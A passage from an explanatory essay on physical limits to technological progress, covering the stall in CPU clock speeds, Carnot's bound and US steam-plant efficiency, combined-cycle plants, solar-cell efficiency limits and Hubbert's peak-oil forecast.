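V_th is the threshold voltage, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature, and q is the charge of an electron. The factor n is slightly above 1 in real transistors. The quantity kT/q, called the *thermal voltage*, is about 26 millivolts at room temperature, and shrinking the transistor does not reduce it.

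By the early 2000s, lowering the threshold voltage was causing substantial leakage. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, report that leakage at high operating temperatures rises tenfold for each drop of about 100 millivolts in the threshold. At that rate, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts makes each transistor leak a hundred times as much, and the number of transistors also doubles with each generation.

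Lowering the supply voltage while keeping the threshold voltage fixed would have saved energy but slowed the transistors, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Horowitz and colleagues describe the choice of voltages as an optimisation. Lowering the threshold allows a lower supply voltage, which saves switching energy until the extra leakage outweighs the saving. The best balance comes when leakage is about 30% of the switching power, although the optimum is quite flat. Once chips had reached it, further shrinking gave designers no reason to lower either voltage much.

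The supply voltage has therefore stayed around 1 volt. Under the old rule of 10 volts per micrometre, chips with 45 nm features would have run on 0.45 volts.

The clock ceiling is thus set partly by physics and partly by cost. Physics determines the thermal voltage, but how much heat a desktop computer can shed depends on how much its owner will spend on fans and how much noise they will tolerate. A tenfold cooling budget would allow a somewhat faster clock, as IBM's mainframes suggest, but clock frequency would not go back to doubling every two years.

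### What engineers knew beforehand

The 1974 paper said that subthreshold behaviour "does not scale as desired". *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a review of old papers, textbooks and roadmaps, found the same warning repeated for decades. In 1995 Dennard and two colleagues wrote that leakage would remain manageable until 2004, a date that proved very accurate. A 1995 textbook pointed out that power was becoming the main concern in CMOS, as it had been in nMOS, but that this time no replacement technology seemed to be "around the corner".

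Few people used these warnings to forecast clock frequency. The industry discussed leakage in its roadmap in 2001, but Markov notes that early roadmap estimates still had processors reaching 10 GHz in the 45 nm generation. According to the review, engineers understood the problem well but were unsure whether someone would find a way around it. That uncertainty was reasonable because the industry's lithographers kept passing the limits they had predicted.

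One forecast did include the condition it depended on. In *The Future of Microprocessors*, Yu (1996), who ran Intel's microprocessor business, predicted a 4 GHz processor for 2006 and wrote that this would take breakthroughs to bring the voltage "way below 1 V". The clock figure proved nearly right because designers accepted more heat instead. But anyone who had followed the voltage after 1996 would have seen by about 2003 that it was not falling as further growth required.

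Two kinds of leakage were also easy to confuse. As the insulating layer under the gate thinned to a few atoms, current began tunneling through it. In 2005 AnandTech, a hardware review site, expected new insulating materials to control leakage and thought single-core processors might still have a future. Chipmakers adopted such a material in 2007, and The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* credits it with letting transistors keep shrinking. Clock frequencies did not resume their rapid rise, though, because the other kind of leakage depends on the thermal voltage, which a better insulator does not change.

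### The cancelled 4 GHz chip

In 2002 Intel showed a Pentium 4 running at 4 GHz, then one at 4.7 GHz, and talked of taking the design to 10 GHz. Its next version, code-named Prescott, used a very long pipeline to reach high clocks. According to AnandTech, Intel expected it to reach 5 GHz, but it stopped at 3.8 GHz after many revisions. At that speed it gave off as much as 115 watts, of which 35 to 50% was leakage. The extra pipeline stages and the circuits that kept them busy also increased power use.

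On 14 October 2004 Intel cancelled the 4 GHz Pentium 4. Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, describes the decision as the end of a 25-year run in which the clock speeds of Intel's PC processors had risen more than 750-fold from 5 MHz. Millison (2004), in *People Watch*, recounts that Craig Barrett, then chief executive, knelt at an industry conference to apologise. Barrett told Gibson (2004), in *Intels Barrett*, that the heat "just gets to be too great" and that Intel called the change of course its "right-hand turn". From then on, the company would use its additional transistors to put several processor cores on each chip.

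Many people expected only a pause in the rise of clock frequencies. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) predicted that Intel would probably pass 4 GHz in 2006. Intel did not sell a desktop processor with a base clock of 4 GHz until 2014.

The switching-power formula shows why more cores were attractive. Suppose a designer replaces one core with two, each running at half the clock frequency. The capacitance doubles and the frequency halves, so power stays the same if the voltage does. But slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. If the voltage falls by 20%, power falls to 2 × 0.8² × 0.5 = 0.64 of the original, and the chip can still do the same total work if the work divides evenly between the cores.

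Bigger single cores were also a poor use of transistors. Gelsinger cites a rule of thumb from a colleague, Fred Pollack, that doubling the area of a core makes it only about 1.4 times as fast. Shekhar Borkar, another Intel researcher, estimated that two smaller cores could offer 70 to 80% more performance, compared with 40% more from one large core.

The idea of putting several processors on one chip predates 2004. In a 1989 talk, Dave House of Intel described a chip for 2000 with four processing units, according to a report that MicroDesign Resources (1997) reprinted. Yu explained in 1996 that this had not happened yet because designers had found it better to let a single processor execute several instructions at once. By 2001 IBM and Sun had designs with several cores on a chip, and Gelsinger's paper recommended the approach. A forecaster worried about clock frequency could therefore have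 identified multicore chips as an alternative years before Intel needed them.

Clock frequencies have risen slowly since then. Intel's Core i9-14900K, from 2023, can reach 6.0 GHz on one core. jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026) found 5.7 GHz a more reliable setting, because the fast core sometimes dropped to 4.7 GHz after running for a while. The rise from 3.8 to 6.0 GHz over 19 years averages about 2.4% a year. Enthusiasts who cool such chips with liquid helium have briefly passed 9 GHz in record attempts, which is still less than half the low end of Gelsinger's range.

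A forecast in 2001 that power consumption would soon end the rapid rise in clock frequency would have been right, but predicting that no ordinary processor would ever pass 4 GHz would have been wrong.

### Faster transistors and colder chips

Individual transistors can switch far faster than any processor's clock. AnandTech put the laboratory record in 2005 at 300 to 500 GHz. The fastest transistors used compounds such as indium phosphide rather than silicon. Similar materials have long been useful in radio equipment, which needs relatively few transistors. A processor needs hundreds of millions or billions of transistors that are cheap, nearly free of defects and can be packed closely without overheating. Faster switching does not prevent overheating, because power still rises with frequency.

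A clock tick also has to last long enough for a signal to pass through a chain of transistors and the wires between them. At 10 GHz, a tick lasts a tenth of a nanosecond. Light travels 3 centimetres through empty space in that time, but signals in a chip's thin wires are much slower. Dennard and colleagues showed in 1974 that shrinking wires does not make them respond faster, because a shorter wire has less capacitance but a thinner one has more resistance, and the two effects cancel. Thinning a wire that still has to cross the whole chip increases its delay. Engineers switched from aluminium to copper, added layers of thicker wires and inserted *repeaters*, circuits that strengthen a signal along the way. Repeaters also use power, and Markov reports that they made up 50 to 80% of the logic gates in high-performance chips by 2014.

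Cooling reduces the thermal voltage itself, but it could not have kept pace with shrinking transistors for long. The 1974 paper discussed lowering the absolute temperature in proportion to the transistor's size, but set the idea aside for devices meant to work at room temperature. Starting at 300 kelvin, four successive shrinks, each to 0.7 times the previous size, would require 210, 147, 103 and then 72 kelvin, the last of which is below the boiling point of nitrogen.

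Moderate cooling brings gains. In their 2006 paper, Dennard and colleagues wrote that circuits could run up to twice as fast at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They also described test circuits redesigned for −50°C, which cut the product of power and delay by a factor of about 2.5. Some mainframes used refrigeration, but it never spread to ordinary computers.

The refrigerator is the main obstacle. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the work needed to pump heat from a cold chip to a warm room:

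minimum work = heat removed × (T_room − T_chip) / T_chip

For a chip that gives off 100 watts at 77 kelvin in a room at 300 kelvin, the minimum refrigeration power is 100 × 223 / 77, or about 290 watts. Real refrigerators need considerably more. A one-off doubling of speed was worth this to a few mainframe buyers, but hardly to laptop buyers, who until 2004 could get the same doubling by waiting about two years. Superconducting circuits, which work at around 4 kelvin, need far more refrigeration power for each watt of heat removed, and Markov still judged them impractical in 2014.

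### Work that divides and work that does not

Several cores get past the clock limit only if the work can be divided among them. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this argument in 1967, and others later wrote it as a formula now called *Amdahl's law*:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

Here p is the share of the original running time that can be divided among processors, and N is the number of processors. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one processor, and 95 of them can be divided. With 20 processors, those 95 minutes shrink to 4.75, but the other 5 remain, so the job takes 9.75 minutes and the speedup is about 10. With a thousand processors, the speedup is 19.6. No number of processors can bring the job below 5 minutes, so the speedup cannot exceed 20.

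John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories replied in 1988 that people rarely use a bigger machine to run the same job. They enlarge the problem until it again takes as long as they are willing to wait. A weather forecaster with more processors, for example, uses a finer grid. Gustafson's formula starts from the running time on the parallel machine:

scaled speedup = (1 − p) + p × N

Suppose a run on 20 processors takes 100 minutes, with one processor working alone for 5 minutes and all 20 working for the other 95. One processor would need 5 + 95 × 20 = 1,905 minutes to do the same work, so the speedup is about 19. With 1,000 processors and the same division of time, the speedup is about 950. Gustafson's group had measured speedups of more than 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors, using three scientific problems that they enlarged to suit the machine.

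The two formulas are consistent because they define p differently. In Amdahl's, p is a share of the time on one processor, and in Gustafson's it is a share of the time on many. Amdahl's law applies when you want the same answer sooner, and Gustafson's when you want a bigger or more detailed answer in the same time. Gustafson also assumes that the part that cannot be divided stays about the same size as the problem grows, which is true of many simulations but not of all programs.

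Engineers have bypassed the clock limit for work that divides well, such as graphics, simulation, serving web pages and training AI models. Power also limits this approach, because with voltage nearly fixed, each generation adds transistors faster than it reduces the energy each one needs. Designers must therefore leave part of a chip switched off or run it slowly. Markov calls the unused part "dark silicon" and cites a projection that it would eventually cover 99% of a chip.

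Additional cores do almost nothing to speed up a long chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. Speeding up such work has depended on making a single core do more.

### Single-thread performance since 2005

A *thread* is one sequence of instructions, and single-thread performance is how fast a processor can run it. AnandTech quotes estimates that processor performance grew by 58% a year from 1985 to 1996 and 41% a year from 1996 to 2004.

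Accounts of what came next differ widely. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) cites Bill Dally of Nvidia, who had expected single-thread performance to grow 19% a year and later estimated the actual rate at nearer 5%. It also cites an AMD graph in which single-thread performance had recently fallen. The article suggests that the 5% estimate and the graph were too pessimistic, and turns to SPEC, a widely used set of test programs.

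The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fitted growth rates to results from successive versions of SPEC's integer tests. Scores rose by about 26% a year on the two versions from the 1990s, about 14% on the versions it dates to 2000 and 2007, and 10.5% on the 2017 version. Performance doubles in three years at 26%, and in about seven at 10.5%. If growth was 14% a year until 2017 and 10.5% afterwards, scores rose roughly tenfold in the twenty years after 2005. At the 1990s rate, they would have risen a hundredfold.

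The clock accounts for only a small part of that tenfold rise. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) suggests as other causes faster memory, larger caches (small, fast memories on the chip) and better *branch prediction*, in which a processor guesses which instructions come next and starts on them early. All of these reduce the time a core spends waiting, so it does more per tick.

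The tenfold figure probably overstates the gain in serial performance, because some of the improvement on these tests came from using several cores. Serial and multicore gains will become harder to separate, since the 2026 version of SPEC includes programs that divide their own work into threads. ServeTheHome notes that this mainly affects the SPECspeed tests, which time one program at a time.

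## Efficiency limits of heat engines and solar cells

The maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures at which it takes in and gives off heat. Spending more on cooling can let a processor's clock run faster, but a bigger budget does not change the formula for a heat engine's maximum efficiency. American steam plants stopped improving far below that maximum, but engineers later found another way to get more electricity from the same fuel.

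### Carnot's bound

A *heat engine* takes in heat at a high temperature, turns part of it into work and gives off the rest at a lower temperature. Coal, nuclear and most gas-fired power stations use heat engines to drive their generators. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that every such engine has a maximum efficiency, which physicists later wrote as a formula:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

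Both temperatures are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). For a plant with steam at 873 K and surroundings at 300 K, the maximum efficiency is 1 − 300/873, or about 66%. A perfect engine would turn 66 of every 100 units of heat into work and give off the other 34.

A perfect engine can also run backwards, like a refrigerator. Given 66 units of work, it draws 34 units of heat from the cold side and delivers 100 to the hot side. Suppose someone built a better engine, which got 70 units of work from 100 units of heat and gave off only 30. Using 66 of those units of work to run the perfect engine backwards would return all 100 units of heat to the hot side. The cold side would have gained 30 units of heat and lost 34, and 4 units of work would be left over. Together, the two engines would get work simply by cooling their surroundings, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out. If they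 could do this, a ship could cross the ocean on heat from the water.

The argument does not depend on steam, pistons or any particular metal, so a better design cannot exceed the limit. But the limit rises with the temperature of the heat supplied. The most advanced gas turbines have a firing temperature of about 1,700°C (1,973 K), which gives a maximum efficiency of 1 − 300/1,973, or about 85%.

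Real steam plants operate well below their efficiency limit. In *Steam Turbine—Quo Vadis?*, Gülen (2021) works through the losses for a modern coal plant, assuming surroundings at 15°C.

| Stage | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Carnot's bound for steam at 600°C | 67% |
| Perfect engine, counting heat that enters below 600°C | 57% |
| After losses in the turbine, pipes and pumps | 47% |
| After losses in the boiler | 43% |
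| After the plant's other electricity use | 42% |

The first drop occurs because water enters the boiler at about 300°C and warms gradually, so it absorbs much of its heat well below the peak temperature. In one Arkansas plant that Gülen analyses, the effective average temperature at which the water absorbs heat is 402°C.

### The American plateau

American steam plants converted, on average, about 3% of their fuel's energy into electricity in 1880 and 22% in 1947. The average reached about 33% in the late 1950s and then stopped rising, according to Gordon (1992), in *Forward into the Past*, a study for the National Bureau of Economic Research. The best coal plant's efficiency rose from 8% in 1900 to 40% at Eddystone, Pennsylvania, in 1960, according to Yeh and Rubin (2007), in *A centurial history of technological change and learning curves*, but by the 1980s the best new American plants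 reached only 37 to 38%.

Gordon's own data, which cover nearly all fossil-fuelled steam plants from 1948 to 1987, show a similar decline among new plants. Coal plants that opened in the mid-1960s needed about 9,500 British thermal units of fuel per kilowatt-hour, and those that opened in the mid-1980s needed 10,600. A kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 of these units, so efficiency fell from about 36% to 32%.

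Most of the earlier gains had come from hotter steam at higher pressure. Yeh and Rubin report that maximum steam temperatures rose from about 260°C in 1900 to 593°C in the 1950s, and that utilities widely adopted boilers running at 621°C in the early 1960s. With surroundings at 300 K, the rise from 260°C to 621°C raised the Carnot limit from about 44% to 66%.

The fire was already much hotter than the steam, with a typical flame temperature of around 2,000°C according to Gülen, but the heat has to pass through metal tubes that must withstand enormous pressure while red hot. Better steels had allowed each earlier advance. Gordon writes that by the 1960s further gains required exotic alloys whose cost rose steeply, and that a temperature increase of 100°F over the plants of the 1950s had made corrosion fifty times as active. Going from 1,000 to 1,100°F raises Carnot's bound only from 63.0%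 to 65.4%, so utilities had to accept far more corrosion for a small saving in fuel.

Utilities then turned to larger units, which cost less per kilowatt to build, but units above 600 megawatts were out of service up to five times as much as units of around 100 megawatts. Many of the new boilers were *supercritical*, meaning they kept water at such high pressure that it turned to steam without boiling. The supercritical share of new installations fell from 63% in 1970–74 to 6% in 1981–82, mainly because these boilers needed unexpected maintenance.

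The historian of technology Richard Hirsh calls the stall "technological stasis". In *Fifteen Years Later*, Hirsh (2013) argues that the behaviour of utility executives, engineers and manufacturers mattered as much as the hardware. For example, Gordon says that before the Second World War, manufacturers fixed the faults in one generation of equipment before moving to the next. After the war, demand for electricity grew so fast that they designed each generation before they had experience with the last, a practice known as "design-by-extrapolation".

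These accounts are not independent. Gordon takes much of the engineering history from a book Hirsh published in 1989, and that book cites Gordon's interviews with plant managers to explain why utilities gave up supercritical boilers. But the fuel data do not depend on the interviews. Gordon also has a good argument that environmental rules did not start the trouble, since serious problems appeared in equipment made in the early 1960s and utilities began responding to regulation only after 1970. Regulation later made matters worse, partly because the equipment that removes sulphur from smoke uses energy.

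Cost probably explains why the plateau lasted so long. Gordon reports that manufacturers learned from the failures of the 1960s and that 1980s equipment broke down much less often, but American utilities still did not return to hotter steam. Yeh and Rubin note that demand for new plants had slowed, which favoured smaller units that gained less from supercritical boilers. In Europe and Japan, where coal cost more, companies kept developing the technology and reached efficiencies of 42 to 44% in the 1990s.

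The John W. Turk plant in Arkansas, which opened in 2012, is the clearest example of the long pause in the United States. Gülen calls it the country's most efficient plant of its type and says it uses 8,730 British thermal units of fuel per kilowatt-hour. That is an efficiency of 39%, slightly below Eddystone's half a century earlier.

### Whether utilities expected the stall

Some engineers were worried early on. Gordon quotes a 1955 engineering study that expressed "every confidence" that better metals and design would make larger units economical. One participant in the discussion that followed said that "size has now outrun progress", but he or she was warning about size rather than efficiency and gave no date for a plateau.

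Most published expectations were more hopeful. Gordon notes that Hirsh's book collects overly optimistic predictions from the 1950s and 1960s of steady increases in temperature, pressure and size. According to the publisher's synopsis, which the bookseller Blackwell's reproduces, most managers did not recognise how severe the technical problems were, or did not want to believe it. About two-thirds of utility management in 1964 were trained engineers, but utilities left most research to their suppliers and in 1970 spent only 0.23% of their revenue on it.

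National average efficiency had stopped rising by the early 1960s, so anyone following it could have seen the trouble by then. It would have been easy to miss, though, because larger plants kept reducing the labour needed per unit of electricity until late in the decade.

The stall mattered more after 1973, when fuel prices rose sharply. As Hirsh explains, utilities could no longer offset higher costs with better technology, so they had to raise their prices after decades of cutting them.

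### The combined cycle

In a gas turbine, the burning gas drives the blades directly. Its heat does not have to pass through the wall of a boiler tube, so the turbine can run at much higher temperatures. The gas leaves at around 600°C, still hot enough to make steam for a second turbine. A *combined-cycle* plant does this by sending the exhaust through a boiler.

If the gas turbine has efficiency η₁ and the steam system turns a share η₂ of the remaining heat into electricity, the total is:

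η = η₁ + η₂ × (1 − η₁)

With η₁ at 42% and η₂ at 38%, this gives 0.42 + 0.38 × 0.58, or about 64%. The 38% for steam is realistic, since Gülen calculates that the best systems recover about 92.3% of the exhaust heat and convert 41.5% of that, or 38.3% overall.

Adding a second engine does not raise the efficiency limit set by Carnot's bound. Suppose two perfect engines run in sequence, the first between T_hot and a middle temperature, T_middle, and the second between T_middle and T_cold. The first leaves a share T_middle/T_hot of the heat unconverted, and the second leaves T_cold/T_middle of the heat it receives. Multiplying these shares gives T_cold/T_hot, the same share that one perfect engine running between T_hot and T_cold would leave. In practice a second engine helps because no single machine makes good use of the whole temperature range.

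The hottest parts of a gas turbine work in gas hot enough to melt them. Davidson and Webber's *The New Dawn of Turbomachinery* describes how engineers keep them intact. They grow blades as single crystals of nickel alloy, which removes the boundaries between grains where the metal is weak, and coat them with a heat-resistant ceramic. They also blow cooler air through the blades and out of tiny holes, so a thin film shields the surface. Only a few companies can make such blades, which is one reason for the long waits for turbines now that data centres have increased demand.

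In *Siemens' large gas turbine breaks world record for combined cycle efficiency*, Kelsall recalls that 60% efficiency was still an ambitious target in European research around the turn of the century. A French plant reached 62.22% in 2016, and one in Japan later reached 63.08%, according to Power Magazine's *GE HA Turbine Snags Another World Record for CCGT Efficiency*. Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* lists Keadby 2 in England at 64.18%, verified on 21 May 2024, and no later plant appears to have beaten it.

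The Japanese figure is gross, meaning it includes the electricity the plant itself uses. If Keadby's figure is also gross, subtracting the 1.6% that Gülen considers an optimistic allowance would leave about 63.2% for the grid. Either way, the best plant is now nearly as efficient as a perfect engine running on 600°C steam. It is about 20 percentage points below the 85% bound for a firing temperature of 1,700°C, but the record rose by only about two points in eight years, and Davidson and Webber report diminishing returns.

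Combined-cycle plants exceeded the efficiency at which steam plants had stalled, but they did not break Carnot's limit. Their limit was higher because they used combustion gas at a higher temperature. An Oklahoma utility had been using gas turbine exhaust to preheat water for a steam plant since 1949, so the alternative was visible before steam plants stalled. EconoTimes' *US energy agency finds gas power plants have become more efficient* reports that American gas plants have improved since 2001, partly because of combined cycles, while coal plants have become slightly less efficient.

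Carnot's bound does not apply to fuel cells, which convert chemical energy into electricity without first turning it into heat. In *Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency* (2025), a German company reports an efficiency of 74.2%. The article presents this as a record for thermal power plants, but Reverion's system uses fuel cells, so it is not a heat engine. Fuel cells have their own thermodynamic bound, about 92% for methane at room temperature. Gas turbines, which are heat engines, remain the usual choice for large power stations, so Carnot's bound still matters.

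### Later gains in steam

Steam plants have also passed their old efficiency plateau. Gordon mentions a "natural theoretical limit of about 48 percent" for them but doesn't derive it. This limit is well below Carnot's bound for 600°C, so it must depend on further assumptions about how a steam plant works.

Two Chinese coal plants have come close to this figure or passed it, depending on how efficiency is measured. Power Magazine's *double reheat* gives the Pingshan Phase II unit a net efficiency of 49.37%, after subtracting the electricity the plant itself uses. A newer plant at Yuncheng, fully in service since July 2026, has a gross design efficiency of 50.05%, according to 柴, 梁 and 李 (2026), in *世界首台630℃二次再热百万千瓦机组投产发电*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The report also says that the plant burns 256.28 grams of standard coal for each kilowatt-hour it supplies, which, at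 29.3 megajoules per kilogram, is a net efficiency of about 48%. The report's claim that Yuncheng is the first coal plant above 50% seems doubtful, because Pingshan's gross efficiency must be higher than its net 49.37%.

American efficiency figures also tend to be lower because they are usually based on all the heat that burning fuel can release, including what goes into water vapour in the exhaust. European and Chinese figures exclude that part. The Arkansas plant is 39% efficient by the American convention and 42.4% by the other. A similar correction would bring both Chinese plants below 48%. It is unclear whether the old limit fell, because Gordon does not say which kind of efficiency it referred to.

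The improvement again depended on better metal. Gülen rates P92, the established boiler steel, for 620°C. Yuncheng reheats its steam to 631°C using a new steel, G115, which engineers first had to learn to weld, according to CGTN's *World's first 630℃ thermal power unit passes test in China* (2026). The reheated steam is only ten degrees hotter than the steam in American boilers of the early 1960s. Most of the efficiency gain since then has come from better turbines, repeated reheating of the steam and more thorough use of waste heat.

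### The Shockley–Queisser limit

In 1961, William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser applied similar reasoning to solar cells in *Detailed Balance Limit of Efficiency of p-n Junction Solar Cells*. A solar cell contains a semiconductor that absorbs *photons*, the particles of light. A photon can free an electron only if its energy is at least the material's *band gap*, which is about 1.12 electronvolts (eV) for silicon.

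Photons with too little energy, which for silicon means infrared wavelengths longer than about 1,100 nanometres, pass through without producing electricity. Photons with more than enough energy lose the excess as heat. A blue photon of 450 nanometres carries about 2.76 eV, but the electron it frees in silicon keeps at most 1.12 eV, so about 59% of the energy is lost. A smaller band gap absorbs more photons but wastes more energy from each, and a larger one has the opposite effect. Shockley and Queisser calculated that even with the best band gap, these two losses limit efficiency to about 44%.

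A solar cell also loses energy by emitting light. A material that absorbs light must also emit some, because otherwise it could not stay in balance with surroundings at the same temperature. Some of the freed electrons therefore fall back and give off light before they can do any work, which lowers the voltage the cell can deliver. Shockley and Queisser included this loss and found a maximum efficiency of about 30%, treating the Sun as an ideal glowing body at 6,000 K. For the standard spectrum that engineers now use for sunlight at ground level, the maximum is about 33.7%, at a band gap of 1.34 eV.

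The calculation assumes that the cell has a single band gap and a single *junction*, the boundary between two layers that separates the charges. It also assumes that each photon frees at most one electron, that excess energy turns into heat, and that no lens or mirror concentrates the light. The limit has held for cells that meet these assumptions. The best single-junction cells, made from gallium arsenide, had reached an efficiency of 29.1% by 2018.

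Silicon's limit is lower, at about 29.4%, because its freed electrons can also pass their energy to one another instead of giving off light. In September 2026 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi reached 28.29%, a record for single-junction silicon cells that a German institute confirmed (Bellini, 2026, *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*). That is about 96% of the limit, so these cells have little efficiency left to gain.

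### Stacked cells

Engineers can bypass the single-junction limit by placing one cell on top of another. The top layer of this *tandem* cell has a larger band gap, so it gets more energy from blue and green photons. It lets red and infrared photons through to the layer below. If the top layer has a gap of 1.7 eV, for example, an electron freed by that blue photon can keep up to 1.7 eV instead of 1.12 eV.

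The top layer in many recent tandems is a *perovskite*, a crystal that manufacturers can deposit as a thin film on ordinary silicon. LONGi's tandem cells reached 33.9% in November 2023, just above the single-junction limit, and 34.6% in June 2024. In July 2026 the company announced 35.5%, which the European Solar Test Installation had certified (Ojha, 2026, *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*). This is a record for silicon-perovskite tandems, but stacked cells made from more expensive semiconductors had already gone higher by 2022. They had reached 39.5% with three junctions in ordinary sunlight, and 47.6% with four junctions in light concentrated several hundred times by lenses.

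Stacked cells have higher limits. These approximate values come from the same kind of calculation, except the last, which is Carnot's bound with the Sun as the hot side.

| Type of converter | Maximum efficiency |
|---|---|
| One junction, ordinary sunlight | 33.7% |
| Two junctions, ordinary sunlight | about 45% |
| Unlimited junctions, ordinary sunlight | about 68% |
| Unlimited junctions, fully concentrated sunlight | about 87% |
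| Carnot's bound, Sun at about 5,800 K | about 95% |

LONGi's tandem is about ten percentage points short of the limit for two junctions. More junctions would raise the limit, but each one adds less than the last and makes the cell harder to manufacture.

Record cells are also more efficient than the panels people can buy. Ojha reports that LONGi's tandems reached 34.3% at 261 square centimetres and 32.2% at 274, and the larger cell's efficiency is below the single-junction limit. A finished panel loses more energy in its wiring, its glass and the gaps between cells. Most silicon panels on sale in the mid-2020s converted roughly 21 to 24% of sunlight into electricity. Buyers also expect a panel to last 25 years or more outdoors, and perovskites tend to break down in heat, moisture and light. Certifying that a design works doesn't show that a company can sell it at a competitive price.

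### What forecasters could learn from the bounds

In 1960 the best American steam plant was 40% efficient, and the Carnot limit was about 66%. American coal plants then made no further progress for decades, even though the limit left room for plenty. The limit was correct but too loose for a forecaster to predict the stall from it.

Extrapolating the trend would not have made the bound relevant either. Yeh and Rubin fitted a curve in which the efficiency of the best coal plants rises by 3.3% of its previous value each time the world's cumulative coal-fired capacity doubles. On that curve, efficiency would not reach 66% until the world had built about 14 million gigawatts of coal-fired capacity, nearly 7,000 times what they expected by 2030. Long before then, the available steels and the price of fuel would determine how much it was worth raising efficiency.

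The solar limit was more useful for forecasting. Silicon cells converted about 14% of sunlight in 1961, and a forecaster who predicted then that they would never pass about 30% would still be right. But a true bound shows only where progress must end, not where it will stall before that. Nobody could have used the calculation to predict that reaching 28% would take 65 years, or that anyone would be able to do it cheaply.

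## The predicted peak of American oil production

Oil production is limited by a finite stock, so it eventually falls as fields empty, whereas the efficiency of solar cells levels off as it approaches its limit. Faster growth in oil production also brings the fall closer.

The best-known forecast of a stock limit came from M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, who told an oil industry meeting in March 1956 that American output would peak within about fifteen years. Output peaked in 1970, fell for most of the next four decades and then passed its 1970 record in 2018. People still disagree about whether Hubbert was right.

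### Hubbert's method

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) started from two facts about any fuel that people burn far faster than it forms. Annual production is zero before extraction begins and zero again once the fuel is gone. The area under the production curve between those points is the total ever produced, which cannot exceed the amount originally in the ground.

American oil output grew 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Growth then slowed, but the country still produced as much oil in the 16 years to 1955 as in the previous 80. By the end of 1955 producers had extracted 52.5 billion barrels, including 2.42 billion that year.

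Hubbert based his estimate of the eventual total on a survey by L. G. Weeks of Standard Oil, who had estimated 110 billion barrels for the country's land area. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion, partly because recovery methods had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore fields, for a total of 150 billion. Each grid rectangle on his graph represented 25 billion barrels, so the area under the whole curve had to equal six rectangles, and past production had already filled two. Output was still rising, and the remaining four rectangles had to include a long decline, because old fields empty slowly. This left little choice about where to put the peak, and Hubbert drew it at about 1965. In case 150 billion was too low, he drew a second curve for 200 billion barrels, which peaked at about 1970.

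Hubbert drew both curves by hand and adopted an equation only later, according to Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*. In that equation, cumulative production Q follows an S-curve towards a fixed total U:

annual production = r × Q × (1 − Q/U)

Here r is the growth rate in the early years, when almost all the oil is still in the ground. As Q rises, the first part of the formula grows and the part in brackets shrinks. Their product is greatest when Q is half of U, so output peaks at r × U / 4 barrels a year, when half the oil is gone.

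Wikipedia's *Hubbert peak theory* restates both 1956 curves with r at 6%. With that rate, the 200-billion-barrel curve peaks at 3 billion barrels a year, as Hubbert forecast. The 150-billion-barrel curve peaks at 2.25 billion, less than the United States was already producing in 1955, so the restatement cannot be right for that curve.

### Why a larger stock made little difference

The second curve assumed a third more oil than the first but delayed the peak by only about five years. When output grows exponentially, even a large addition to the stock does not last long. If producers extract P₀ barrels in the first year and output grows at a continuous rate g, the time they take to extract R barrels is

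T = ln(1 + g × R / P₀) / g

If the total was 150 billion barrels, the halfway point was 75 billion, and at the start of 1956 producers were 22.5 billion short of it. If the total was 200 billion, they were 47.5 billion short. The table shows when they would have reached halfway if output had stayed at its 1955 level or grown from there at the old rate of 7.9% a year.

| Total (billion barrels) | Left before halfway | Halfway year, constant output | Halfway year, 7.9% growth |
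|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 22.5 | 1965 | 1963 |
| 200 | 47.5 | 1975 | 1968 |
| 300 | 97.5 | 1996 | 1974 |
| 590 | 242.5 | 2056 | 1984 |

The two larger totals come from the other side of the debate. Deming reports that the Department of the Interior considered 300 billion barrels reasonable in 1956, and Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists a 590 billion estimate that the US Geological Survey was defending by 1962. Raising the total from 150 to 590 billion delays the halfway point by 91 years if output is constant, but by only 21 years if output grows 7.9% a year.

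Forecasters can therefore disagree widely about the size of a stock and still roughly agree about when it will run short, if they expect fast growth. The same arithmetic applies to other stocks, including the text used to train AI models, which some people compare to fossil fuel. But an accurate forecast also requires the right growth rate. American oil output grew by only about 2.3% a year between 1955 and 1970. At that rate, the extra 50 billion barrels would have delayed the halfway point by about eight years rather than five.

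### Output since the forecast

According to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), which compiles the US government's energy statistics, American crude oil production peaked in 1970 but is now much higher than it was then.

| Year | Output (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|
| 1955 | 6.81 |
| 1970 | 9.64 |
| 1976 | 8.13 |
| 1985 | 8.97 |
| 2008 | 4.95 |
| 2018 | 10.96 |
| 2025 | 13.7 |

The 1970 production figure in EIA's *Crude Oil Production and Crude Oil Well Productivity, Selected Years, 1954-2010* amounts to 3.5 billion barrels for the year. Hubbert's higher curve had peaked at 3 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. His date was right, but actual output was about 17% higher than he predicted.

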